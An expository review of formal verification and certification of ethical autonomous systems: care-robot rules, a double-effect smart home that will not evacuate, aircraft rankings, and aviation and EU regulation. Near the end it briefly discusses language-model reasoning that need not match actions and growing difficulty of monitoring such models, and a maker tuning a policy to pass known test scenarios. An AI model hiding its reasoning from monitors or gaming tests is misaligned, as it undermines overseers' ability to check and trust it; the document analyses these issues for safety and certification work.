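Suppose a patient sprains an ankle halfway through the first exercise. They did too few repetitions, but the robot has not encouraged them yet, so it urges them to carry on. It alerts the nurse only when it evaluates the rule again, with the encouragement on record. If the patient instead sprains an ankle on the last repetition, they have done enough, so the robot shows the next exercise a minute later. S2 does not alert the nurse at first in either case, even though the robot already has the information that the patient is hurt.

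De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds in proportion and distinguishes a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts a session. They add that severe problems belong in the robot's ordinary program, outside the SLEEC rules. The first reason is unpersuasive because "physical problem" is one of the conditions the robot receives. When that condition is true, the robot learns nothing more about why the patient stopped by encouraging them. The second reason does not cover moderate injuries, such as a sprain, unless the ordinary program handles those too.

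The result depends on where the brackets go. De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard and colleagues, who read each exception as an exception to the one before it:

show next, unless too few (encourage, unless encouraged (ask, unless hurt (alert nurse)))

Troquard and colleagues mention another possible reading, in which each exception applies to everything before it:

(((show next, unless too few: encourage), unless encouraged: ask), unless hurt: alert nurse)

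On this second reading, the robot calls the nurse immediately if the user has a physical problem, regardless of the other conditions. Calinescu and colleagues state that the "outermost" exception decides, which seems to be the same reading. The curtains rule gives the same results under both readings, so it could not have revealed the difference. In either case, the robot opens the curtains for a distressed user, whether or not the user is dressed.

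If the second reading were adopted everywhere, a patient who needed encouragement earlier but has since completed the exercise would wrongly get a question on the screen instead of the next exercise. A more direct fix would be to restrict S2 to patients without a physical problem and write a separate rule that alerts the nurse for patients who have one.

The 750 tests could not have revealed any of this, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same reading of "unless" that they had programmed. For a hurt patient who had done too few repetitions and had not yet been encouraged, the expected answer was to encourage them. The enforcer's agreement with the expected answers shows that it applies the rules as defined.

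As printed, rule S1 has the robot ask a patient who values privacy whether the door can stay open when the room is warm, "unless permission was not asked". Taken literally, this means the robot never asks, because it does nothing if it has not already asked. The intended wording was presumably "unless permission was *already* asked". Either version would pass tests with random conditions if the expected answers came from the same wording, because the tests set "permission asked" to true or false without waiting for the robot to ask.

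### Proof before use and enforcement during use

A proof done before the robot is used covers every execution of a model, which is how the ALMI check found that the robot finished its errand first. An enforcer needs no model of the robot's decision-making. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the robot may plan or learn by any method, since the enforcer only needs to know the current conditions and be able to give the robot tasks. The enforcer can also take new rules when a patient's preferences change, whereas a proof would have to be redone.

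An enforcer responds only to the current situation, so its response may come late. The robot can switch tasks only once it reaches a state in which switching is safe, which may take some time if it is carrying boiling water. The 76 milliseconds include neither this wait nor the time the robot takes to notice a fall. Showing that the robot can always meet its obligations in time requires a proof that covers all its possible executions.

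The two methods therefore work best together. Designers can check the rules for conflicts and prove that the robot can obey them, then enforce the rules while it operates. De Sanctis and colleagues check their rules for inconsistencies before loading them. Neither method prevents errors caused by the camera miscounting repetitions.

Neither method measures whether patients are better off. The 750 test cases used simulated conditions and no patients, and the study reports no review of the rules by patients or clinicians. The researchers say the encouragement in S2 promotes the patient's good because it supports physical activity. Some patients may exercise more because of it, but others may feel nagged and give up sooner. To find out, somebody would have to compare patients who train with and without the rule on how many sessions they complete, how often they get hurt and whether they want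 to use the robot again.

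## How can a provably obeyed rule be the wrong rule?

Dennis and Fisher wanted a smart home to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights, so that people could see, and evacuating everybody. They gave it a well-known ethical principle, a few lines describing causes and effects, and two numbers, and the house would not evacuate anyone. The program applied the principle correctly, but the small downside of turning on the lights ruled out the evacuation. We can call this a mistake without a theory of ethics, because the house did not do what its designers intended.

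### Double effect in five conditions

The principle is the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology and deals with acts that have both good and bad consequences. It can allow harm as a side effect of a good act, but never as a means to a good end. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned it into five conditions that a program can check:

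1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

Here something is "good" if the designer has given it a positive number, called its utility, and "bad" if that number is negative. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that judges the same situation by several principles, including utilitarianism, which picks the action with the highest total utility. The smart home runs on Juno, a new version of HERA built in the MCAPL framework so that AJPF can check it.

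To check the fourth condition, the program must determine what is a means to what. It treats *x* as a cause of *y* if both happen and *y* would not have happened without *x*. It tests this by switching *x* off in its model, leaving everything else unchanged and recalculating.

In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a care robot lies to the elderly Mr. Smith, telling him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief has a utility of −1, but it gets him to exercise and become healthy, which has a utility of 5. Utilitarianism permits the lie, but double effect forbids it because a harm may not be the means to a good, and without the false belief he would not have exercised.

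### A fire at night

The designer describes the house in a causal model, which gives one rule for each consequence. Dennis and Fisher's simplified model contains these:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if it attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

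In the slide set *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) adds the obvious rule that a fire means danger. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because they consume resources, people being safe has a utility of 10, and everything else has a utility of 0.

In a fire at night, the house has four options:

| Action | Do people get out? | Total utility | Why double effect rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
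| Do neither | No | 0 | Nothing good comes of it |
| Turn on the lights | No | −1 | The balance is negative |
| Attempt an evacuation | No | 0 | Nobody can see, so nothing good comes of it |
| Do both | Yes | 9 | The lights are a means to safety |

The designers wanted the last option, which easily passes the fifth condition but fails the fourth. If the program switches the lights off in the model, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights, which have a negative utility, are therefore a cause of people's safety. The sizes of the utilities make no difference. The option would still fail if lighting had a utility of minus one thousandth and safety had a utility of one million.

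Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition, but the simplified model as printed fails two others. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, although this has negative utility, which breaks the second condition. The third condition fails because the model lists people leaving the house as intended, which has no utility of its own, but doesn't list safety. Simplifying the model for print may have caused these two failures, but any repair would have to address them.

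In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues specify that Juno does nothing when no action is permissible. They also derive the general property that Juno's ethical reasoner has judged every action it performs permissible, except doing nothing. Because of that exception, the property holds even if the house does the worst thing it can, which is to let its residents burn. HERA doesn't apply double effect to inaction either, because doing nothing has no direct consequences in its models.

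### Where the cost goes

In the model, the lights and the lie to Mr. Smith have the same structure, in which something worth −1 leads through neutral events to something much better. A person would say that deceiving Mr. Smith wrongs someone and that using some electricity doesn't. The model has only one kind of negative value, so it can't represent this difference.

The researchers behind the 2021 paper could not agree on how to resolve the case. Dennis and Fisher later leaned towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. It matters a great deal where the −1 goes:

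| What has the utility of −1 | Verdict on lighting and evacuating |
|---|---|
| The act of turning on the lights | Forbidden: the act itself is bad |
| The lights being on | Forbidden: a bad consequence is a means to safety |
| The electricity consumed because the lights are on | Permitted, if the model also lists safety as intended |

In the last row, the program can switch off the electricity consumption in the model without turning off the lights, so the consumption is not a means to anything. Real lights need electricity, so putting consumption before light in the causal chain would be more physically accurate, but the program would then refuse again. The repair works only if the designer orders the causes to give the wanted answer.

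Under utilitarianism, the house would evacuate in all three cases, which may explain why nobody had to settle the question earlier. An example in the 2021 paper attaches the cost to electricity consumed, while its description of the case study attaches a small cost to turning on the lights. The difference is harmless under utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, the only kinds that paper tested.

The text of the 2024 article allows an intended consequence to be neutral, but its formula requires every intended consequence to be good. The repaired model would therefore still fail unless the designer stopped listing the lights as intended. The printed fourth condition is also stricter than HERA's. It requires everything that a bad consequence causes to be bad as well, so it would forbid the lights merely for helping people to see, even if seeing had no value.

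One of HERA's own examples is surprising in the opposite direction. A boat carrying four people is about to sink, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest overboard. HERA's verdict is that double effect permits this. In its model, the throw keeps the boat afloat, the man's death contributes nothing to that, and he would have drowned anyway. If the modeller had added "the man is in the sea" as a bad consequence that keeps the boat afloat, the same five conditions would have forbidden the throw.

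### A ranking printed upside down

The aircraft work of 2013 has a simpler case. An unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right. In the text, Dennis and colleagues rank a collision with the manned aircraft as the gravest violation, with the highest number. The program listing in the same paper has the numbers the other way round:

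| Principle | Rank in the text | Rank in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Do not collide with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Do not collide with people | 3 | 2 |
| Do not collide with manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damage to the aircraft and hitting the person. Going straight on risks hitting the manned aircraft. With the ranks in the text, the worst violations are 2, 3 and 4 respectively, so the agent turns left.

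Suppose an agent used the ranks in the listing but kept the convention that a higher number means a more serious violation. The worst violation would be rank 1 for going straight on and rank 4 for either turn, because both turns damage the agent's own aircraft. The agent would therefore go straight on into the manned aircraft. If that route were unavailable, it would compare the turns at the next rank down, where only the left turn has a violation, and turn right towards the person.

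This discrepancy is in a printed paper, and there is no sign that the actual program had the fault. Both the paper and Dennis's slides report that the agent turns left. The most likely explanation is a printing or copying error. A different convention, with 1 as the most serious rank, would not explain the discrepancy, because the listing for the intruder scenario follows the text. Under the opposite convention, the agent in that scenario would have returned to base before trying a left turn, which is not what the researchers describe. They model-checked only the intruder scenario, so no published proof in that paper depends on the brake listing.

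If the error had reached the program, a proof could have missed it. Suppose the property were that the agent never selects a plan when an untried one has a less grave worst violation, with "grave" defined by the agent's own policy. The agent would satisfy this property while driving into the other aircraft. If somebody instead wrote the intended order into the property by hand, as the researchers did for the intruder, the property would allow the agent to risk hitting the manned aircraft only if every untried plan carried the same risk. The left turn does not carry that risk, so the checker would report an error. A maker who wants this protection has to write the ranking into the property from an independent source rather than copy it from the program.

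### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A system can also obey its rules by never doing anything they apply to. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. For example, the statement "every patient who complained received an answer" is true in a hospital where nobody complained.

Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, wrote rules for systems that look for signs of mental illness in people's financial data, such as the heavier spending that can accompany a manic episode. In plain words, the main rules are:

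- Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is informed and acts voluntarily.
- Once a participant withdraws, their consent is invalid at all later times.
- The system must not collect or use data without valid consent.
- It must not collect identifying details unless the research needs them.
- If the system is responsible, it must be fair, reduce bias and not discriminate.

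Adedeji and colleagues gave the rules to Z3, a solver that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. Z3 found one, so the rules don't contradict each other. But in the situation it found, no system ever collected or used any data, and no participant ever withdrew. The researchers call this model vacuous and point out that a consistency check isn't meant to find realistic behaviour.

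They therefore ran two other kinds of test. For each rule, they described a violation, such as collecting data without valid consent, and used Z3 to confirm that the rules excluded it. They also described a system that collects data with all requirements met, and used Z3 to confirm that the rules allowed it. The second test was needed to detect vacuity, because rules that banned all data collection would have passed every other check.

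Each violation test mostly repeats a rule with a "not" in front, so the tests would catch a typing error but are unlikely to reveal that the rule itself is wrong. The discrimination rule begins "if the system is responsible", so a system that discriminates satisfies it as long as nobody has labelled the system responsible. A test that left out the label would have exposed this gap. The withdrawal rule stops data collection after a participant leaves, as intended, but it also shuts out a participant who signs up again a year later, a problem someone would find only by thinking of that case.

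### Asking for the answer in a particular case

The smart home passes Dennis and Fisher's check that a program follows its ethical theory, but fails their check that it gives the agreed answer in a particular case. The natural property to check here is that the house evacuates whenever there is a fire, whatever the time or circumstances. Dennis's slides distinguish "sanity checks", such as overriding safety concerns and legal constraints, from probing specific cases, and the fire property could count as either.

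The 2021 paper had proved such a property with AJPF:

□(**B** fire → ◇**D** evacuate)

**D** means that the agent has attempted the action. The property held for the utilitarian and Kantian agents in every combination and sequence of contexts. The Kantian principle that nobody may be used merely as a means can only rule out actions, so the Kantian agent used a utilitarian calculation to choose among the rest. The proof did not cover double effect, so it does not show whether the property holds for an agent that follows that theory.

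The formula is also too weak, because an attempt to evacuate people is enough to satisfy it. A house that ordered everybody out in the dark would pass, although in Dennis and Fisher's model nobody would leave. A better property would require that, when the order comes, people are able to see.

Even a well-chosen scenario is checked against the designer's model of the world, which may be wrong. The model may assume that people can see the exits when the lights are on, but smoke could hide them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises the related concern that people have to write HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent can't revise them when circumstances change.

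The choice of scenarios matters too. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, had already suggested using a model checker to check whether a HERA model matches people's intuitions. In their example, the house could keep a child quiet with a video game, which they treat as bad for the child, so that the mother can wrap presents or watch television. Under double effect, the house must refrain because it would be using a bad means to a good end. Many parents would accept that answer, so a designer who tested only this case would have gained confidence in the condition that later blocked the evacuation.

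An ordinary evening would have been a more useful test than a fire, and the designer could have found the fault that way. Dennis's slides assign a utility of 2 to people's ability to see in some contexts. If the lights have a utility of −1, double effect would then forbid the house from turning them on for somebody reading, because the lights are again a means to something good.

The 2021 paper recommends using counterexamples to show users how a change they made has gone wrong. Here, the counterexample would be a fire at night with the lights off. It shows where the problem occurs but not how to fix it, and the researchers disagreed about the fix even after they understood the problem. Conflict between principles is another warning sign, which HERA can reveal because it can apply several principles to one situation. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask people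 when the principles conflict. Hesitating would be a poor plan during a fire, but a designer could look for such conflicts beforehand.

Conflict checks find fewer of these errors. Juno lets a designer change the model for a context, such as night, and Dennis and colleagues require that two contexts which can occur together never give the same thing different values. In their example, being able to see is worth 10 by default and 0 at night. If a designer raised the value for fires, the check would find a clash, because a fire can happen at night, and somebody would have to decide which value applies then. Like the conflict checks for SLEEC rules, this check finds contradictions between entries. It would miss the error in the house that would not evacuate, where no entries contradicted each other, and it would miss a ranking that is consistent but upside down.

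### Why approval is not enough

People disagree about many ethical dilemmas, so designers often ask the stakeholders a system will affect to review and approve its values and their order. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home example to refute the argument that this approval makes the system correct by construction, with no need for further verification.

Each part of the model is easy to approve on its own. Lighting costs a little, safety is worth much more, people need light to find their way out, and nobody should use harm as a means. The refusal to turn on the lights follows only from combining these parts. Dennis and Fisher had not fully grasped the conditions themselves, and they expect that many people would miss the problem even with the whole model in plain language, particularly people without training in tracing logical consequences.

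This argument is strong against approving only the parts, but weaker against approval in general, because people can also approve outcomes. Hardly anyone would approve "in a fire at night, the house stays dark and does nothing", and a model checker can produce such outcomes as counterexamples. Stakeholders would still see only the cases that somebody had the checker test. They might also be the wrong people to ask, and the 2021 paper raises the question of whom designers consult and whom they leave out.

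More careful consultation at the start would help, but Dennis and Fisher note that it isn't always possible, since a system might keep learning its users' values after installation. They suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem to conflict with standard ethics.

A preference in the 2021 paper shows why it would be worth rerunning scenarios after the causal model changes. Residents being awake at night has a utility of −1, which is reasonable in a house that should let people sleep. But people have to wake up to escape a fire. If a designer added that fact to the model, waking them would become a bad means to a good end, and under double effect the house would again do nothing, even with the penalty for the lights corrected. Rerunning the fire scenario would reveal the error.

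## What part can such proofs play in certification?

The maker of a pilotless aircraft needs certification before the aircraft can fly over a town. Certification is a regulator's approval, based on evidence that the aircraft meets the applicable requirements. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call it a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that a certificate means the system is legally considered safe enough and the risk of using it is acceptable, not that safety is guaranteed.

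### The rest of the evidence

A certifier asks for requirements, for evidence that the system meets each one, and for an argument that connects the two. Engineers call this argument an assurance case or, when it concerns safety, a safety case. For the aircraft that runs low on fuel, it would need at least these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The maker has identified the emergencies that matter | Hazard analysis |
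| The ranking of principles is acceptable | Review by the regulator, pilots and the public |
| The agent follows the ranking, given its beliefs | Model checking |
| The model checker gives correct answers | Tests of the checker, or the same check with a second tool |
| The camera and the planner recognise people on the ground | Tests in the conditions the aircraft will meet |
| The aircraft can fly the route the agent chooses | Control analysis, simulation and flight tests |

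Model checking supports one of the six, and the others cover the assumptions on which the proof depends.

Aviation also typically requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Test flights alone cannot show this, since a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. A proof about the agent does not establish such a probability either. Suppose an emergency landing comes up once in 100,000 flight hours, and the planner overlooks the people in one field in a thousand. The aircraft would then mistake an occupied field for an empty one about once in 100 million hours. The proof would still be valid, but if each mistake is catastrophic, the failure rate would be ten times the limit.

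Physical tests also reveal problems that proofs and simulations miss. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, then checked the system with Dafny before use and with monitors while it ran. Some requirements seemed to be met in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed the limits of the hardware.

### Where DO-178C stops

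Aviation regulators already accept formal proof as evidence about software. The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, changes some of the standard's objectives for makers who use formal methods, so a proof can replace some of the usual tests, though some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. The maker has to show that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and has to justify the assumptions behind the proof. A maker who relied on AJPF would therefore have to do this for AJPF.

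Outside aviation, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for all but the least critical software.

DO-178C is about whether software meets its requirements, which have to come from somewhere else. That works for an autopilot, because engineers can specify how closely it must hold an altitude, but it works less well for an agent that replaces a pilot's judgement, which nobody has written down.

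Fisher and colleagues mention a flight on which an engine exploded and triggered many seemingly unrelated warnings. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. There is no requirement that a pilot notice when a wing has come off, but an autonomous system would need one. Under DO-333, a maker could submit a proof that the agent avoids the field with the people in it. The standard would not help the regulator decide whether that was the right requirement or how many others were missing.

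### Requirements from a pilot's licence

The 2020 framework divides an autonomous system into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Example | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Adjusts continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Theorem proving, hybrid models, tests |
| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, monitoring |
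| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules run out or should give way | Airmanship | Model checking of the agent's own program |

Earlier designs separated high-level decisions from low-level control, and some had a separate component for ethics or safety. The framework adds the distinction between rules and principles. This would let a regulator check ordinary behaviour against existing law and concentrate on the much smaller part that may break the law.

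Deciding when control should pass from the rules to the principles is difficult. In Ethan, control passes when no ordinary plan is left, which can be too late. Fisher and colleagues ask regulators to settle when a system may override a rule, how it should recognise such a situation and how it should then choose. Regulators may decide that a system should never override a rule. Fisher and colleagues report that German law, at the time they wrote, did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, because saving one life does not justify endangering another. Under such a law, a car that sped to hospital could be following a verified ethical policy and still be acting illegally.

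They suggest finding the missing requirements by starting from how people qualify for the same job. A pilot's licence covers physical skill, knowledge of aircraft and rules, and a sense of which rules matter most. Simulation can assess a program's skill, but examiners would have to use scenarios or proofs to assess its knowledge, because a program could pass a written exam by memorising the rulebook without being able to apply it.

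Their example of a sense of priorities is a drone that is about to crash near a geofence, a virtual boundary around an area it must not enter. If the area behind the fence is empty and the drone would otherwise crash in a populated one, the operator should warn air traffic control and cross the fence. If the drone's program represents these priorities explicitly, engineers can verify them. Otherwise they can only test how the drone behaves.

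The licence also leaves out what examiners take for granted. Nobody tests whether a pilot wants to survive or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. For a program, somebody has to think of each of these assumptions and write it down, and it is not obvious when the list is complete. Regulators would also have to specify how much the system must accomplish, because an automated air traffic controller could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

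### A helicopter that picks its landing site

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu tried this approach on one task. Pilots of the US Navy's H-60 helicopters sometimes have to land on unprepared ground, such as a field or a gap between buildings. The Navy certifies the helicopter by reviewing technical evidence, but it qualifies pilots when a commanding officer trusts their judgement. Costello and Xu wanted evidence that could replace this trust.

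They interviewed senior officers, followed junior pilots through their training and reduced the task to eight yes-or-no assessments:

| Assessment | Condition for landing |
|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees forward or aft and 2 degrees sideways |
| Obstructions | None in the circle that would prevent a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
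| Power | A reserve of 10% throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover over the site |
| Way out | A valid escape route |

Eight such assessments have 256 possible combinations of results, and the helicopter may land only if all eight are positive. It keeps checking during the approach, and if a condition fails, it takes the escape route, returns to its starting point and looks for another site until it has only enough fuel to fly home.

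Costello and Xu wrote the requirements in PVS, a theorem prover, and tried the model on 11 imaginary sites. The model accepted the one site that met every requirement and rejected the other ten, each of which failed one. They state that this is not formal verification of the helicopter's software. Each condition is a single true-or-false value, and the hard judgements, such as whether a bush is tall enough to tip the helicopter over, are among the assumptions. They concede that the table of 256 outcomes may seem trivial, but say a Navy reviewer would use it as evidence.

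A useful proposal is for the reviewer to approve any spot on a football pitch that passes all eight assessments, without having to predict which one the helicopter will choose. The evidence then concerns what the helicopter will not do. Model checking suits this purpose because it can rule out a forbidden choice in every execution of a model.

The protocol also shows how validation can fail. Taken literally, the wind condition forbids landing in still air, yet Costello and Xu give an empty football pitch in calm wind as an example of an easy landing. The PVS model could not reveal the mismatch because it includes only the statement that the wind is within limits, without any wind speeds. Four commanders with the authority to qualify pilots agreed that the protocol was adequate if its assumptions held, but they had helped to write the requirements, so their approval was not an independent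 review.

The protocol is simpler than a pilot's judgement in an ethically important way, because it never accepts the extra risk of having no escape route, even to collect a dying casualty. Naval crews abandon some low-priority missions when there is no escape route, which implies that they may accept the risk if the mission matters enough. Always refusing it makes the helicopter easier to certify, but the Navy would have to accept that the helicopter will refuse some landings a pilot would attempt. The protocol also assumes that the helicopter can always abort, so it doesn't rank the bad options in an engine failure just above the ground.

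Costello and Xu have yet to carry out the simulation and flight tests in their plan. They submitted their evidence to the Navy's certification officials for the next revision of the approval process, which had no procedure for autonomous decisions.

### Checking that the certificate still applies

Certification usually assumes that engineers can identify a finite, fixed list of hazards in advance. But sensors drift and surroundings change, so an approved robot may gradually leave the conditions that the regulator considered. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher and colleagues propose that the robot itself should monitor for this.

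Despite the name, they expect a system only to assess whether it is still within the bounds under which the regulator certified it, not to renew its own certificate. If it is about to leave those bounds, it should act to stop the problem from getting worse. They leave aside how it could return to a certified state.

The agent would consult two descriptions. A "safety model", extracted from the safety case, contains the assumptions and limits behind the approval. A "self model" describes the robot's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second starts to report only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and then tell the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors.

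A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect. The agent may notice readings that look wrong, but a plausible false reading would get past it, as it would get past the monitors for broken assumptions. Someone also has to convert the safety case, which is mostly prose, into a form that a program can consult.

This proposal would be most useful for machines that can stop safely. A factory inspection robot can wait for an engineer when it goes outside its certified bounds, but an aircraft has to keep flying even though its certificate no longer applies.

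### The rules in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems make some decisions under human oversight. Level 3, "advanced automation", covers systems that may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An aircraft that chose its own emergency landing site without a pilot would presumably be Level 3.

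There are no binding rules for that level. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

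EASA's guidance is further along. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August adds Level 3 and symbolic AI, which includes BDI agents. Such guidance can affect certification before it becomes law, as EASA has already applied its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

An industry standard is also close. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. *WG 114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a title that refers only to machine learning. If the scope matches that title, the requirements for a hand-written agent's judgement could be missing from both ED-324 and DO-178C. DO-178C would cover the agent's code,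 and ED-324 would cover the neural network in its camera.

For other products, the EU's AI Act classes AI safety components as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The EU adopted a revision in 2026 that delays some of the Act's requirements, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. Aviation follows a separate route, but EASA's proposed rules carry over the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

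None of these rules makes formal proof compulsory:

| Rule or standard | Formal proof | Ethical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted | None |
| EASA's AI framework | Possible; developers choose their methods | Broad aims such as fairness and transparency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Protection of fundamental rights, in general terms |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Not mentioned | Health and safety only |
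| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Not mentioned | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers |
| Germany's law on autonomous driving (2021) | Not mentioned | Human life comes first; no weighing of people by personal characteristics |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) | Recommended | General principles |

The IEEE document comes closest to requiring proof. It recommends that autonomous systems be transparent, including through "mathematical verifiability" of their reasoning. Fisher and colleagues consider this recommendation too vague to certify anything against. The IEEE's transparency standard, which grew out of the same initiative, defines levels that an assessor can measure, but it covers how well people can understand a system, not what the system should choose.

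Most of the ethical requirements in the table are too vague to verify. Like "danger of collision", "careful and competent" cannot be verified until someone supplies the thresholds.

The German law is the exception, at least in part. When a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the law forbids it to weigh them by characteristics such as age or sex. A model checker could test this by changing the ages in every modelled emergency and checking that the choice stays the same. The proof is easy if the agent never receives anybody's age. Even then, a neural network that detects children less reliably than adults could still make the car treat them differently. The law's priority for human life is a ranking like the one Ethan uses, and it raises the same question of how small a risk to a person should count.

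### Why approved products are hard to find

No product seems to have reached the market with an approval based even partly on a proof about its ethical choices. One reason may be that there was little to approve. Winfield knew of no ethical robots in real use in 2025.

The first obstacle is the lack of an approved procedure. When Costello and Xu wrote, none existed for certifying a machine to do what only qualified pilots may do. They quote a former chief engineer of the US Air Force, who said that only fairly low levels of autonomy had been certified because suitable verification methods were lacking. A maker who pays for a proof therefore cannot know whether it will count toward certification.

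Writing the requirements is also hard. Fisher and colleagues call modelling systems and specifying requirements the biggest bottlenecks for model checking, and standards written in ordinary language must be formalised before a tool can use them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* adds that some techniques well known to academics have never been used regularly, and that research on formal methods often lacks detailed examples of industrial size. Learned systems usually scale better than symbolic agents, which gives companies a reason to choose them even though they are harder to verify.

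Makers can also avoid the question by leaving the decision to a person. A cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps crews compare their options. According to Ryan, the company stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Such a product needs no approved ranking of harms, because the licensed pilot still ranks them.

### The case for asking

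That solution will not work for aircraft without pilots. Eding Yi argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that regulators must both certify the machine and define how much authority it has. An ethical policy written in logic is one way to define that authority, since it specifies which rules the aircraft may break and what must be at stake for it to do so.

Regulators have good reason to ask for a proof when an explicit program makes the ethical choice, because a proof also covers cases that no test has included. The computing time is modest, as most of the checks described so far took between seconds and a few days. Writing the requirement takes more work, but the regulator needs it anyway to judge whether a test flight went well.

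A proof about beliefs would also help after an accident. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has an incorrect belief about the limit with one that speeds because it judges this the only way to avoid a crash. The first needs a better map or camera, but the second followed its policy, so the regulator would have to reconsider that policy.

The main danger in asking for a proof is that the regulator may think it establishes more than it does. A maker could submit a valid proof of a weak formula, such as one satisfied by an aircraft that never checks the ground. The regulator should therefore ask for the formula, a plain-language translation, the list of modelled inputs, and every assumption with the evidence for it. It should also choose some of the test scenarios itself and keep them from the maker until the policy is final. Otherwise the maker could adjust the policy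 to pass those scenarios without fixing its faults in others.

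## Do these methods carry over to learned and language-model agents?

The proofs about the low-fuel aircraft work because AJPF can read its agent's beliefs and plans, which are stored as lists. A neural network has no such lists. It computes its outputs from learned weights, often billions of them, and nobody can point to the entry that records whether it believes the road is clear, so the formula **B** clear(road) has nothing to refer to.

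In a language-model agent, a language model chooses each step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a booking system or a robot arm. The model often writes out its reasoning first. People can read this text, but it is more output from the same network, and nothing forces the action to follow from it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to check.

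Most researchers therefore prove properties of the software around the network rather than of the network itself. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because the claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

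### A symbolic filter on learned proposals

The learned component can propose actions and leave the decision to a verified program. The module that compared a robot's tasks by Asimov's laws already worked this way, with proposals from an ordinary planner. Its proof took the comparison results as inputs, so it does not depend on where the tasks came from. A neural network that proposes up to three tasks could replace the planner, and the proof would still apply.

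The maker would still need evidence about the network, because the module can select only from the tasks the network generates. If those tasks never include stepping into the person's path, the module will correctly select the best one available, but that task won't help the person.

*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) builds the filter into the agent. The programmer writes the agent as a state model, and a language model makes every choice the state model leaves open. LTL constraints narrow those choices further. If the language model picks a step that would break a constraint, the program discards the step and queries the language model again. The example agent learns the grammar of a formal language from documentation and from data on running programs. One constraint prevents the agent from using its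 test data during training, whatever the language model outputs.

The filter works well for a rule about which file to open, because opening a file is a step the program can recognise. "Do not harm people" is a rule about the results of a step, so a person or a program has to predict those results before the filter can apply it.

### Reinforcement learning under norms

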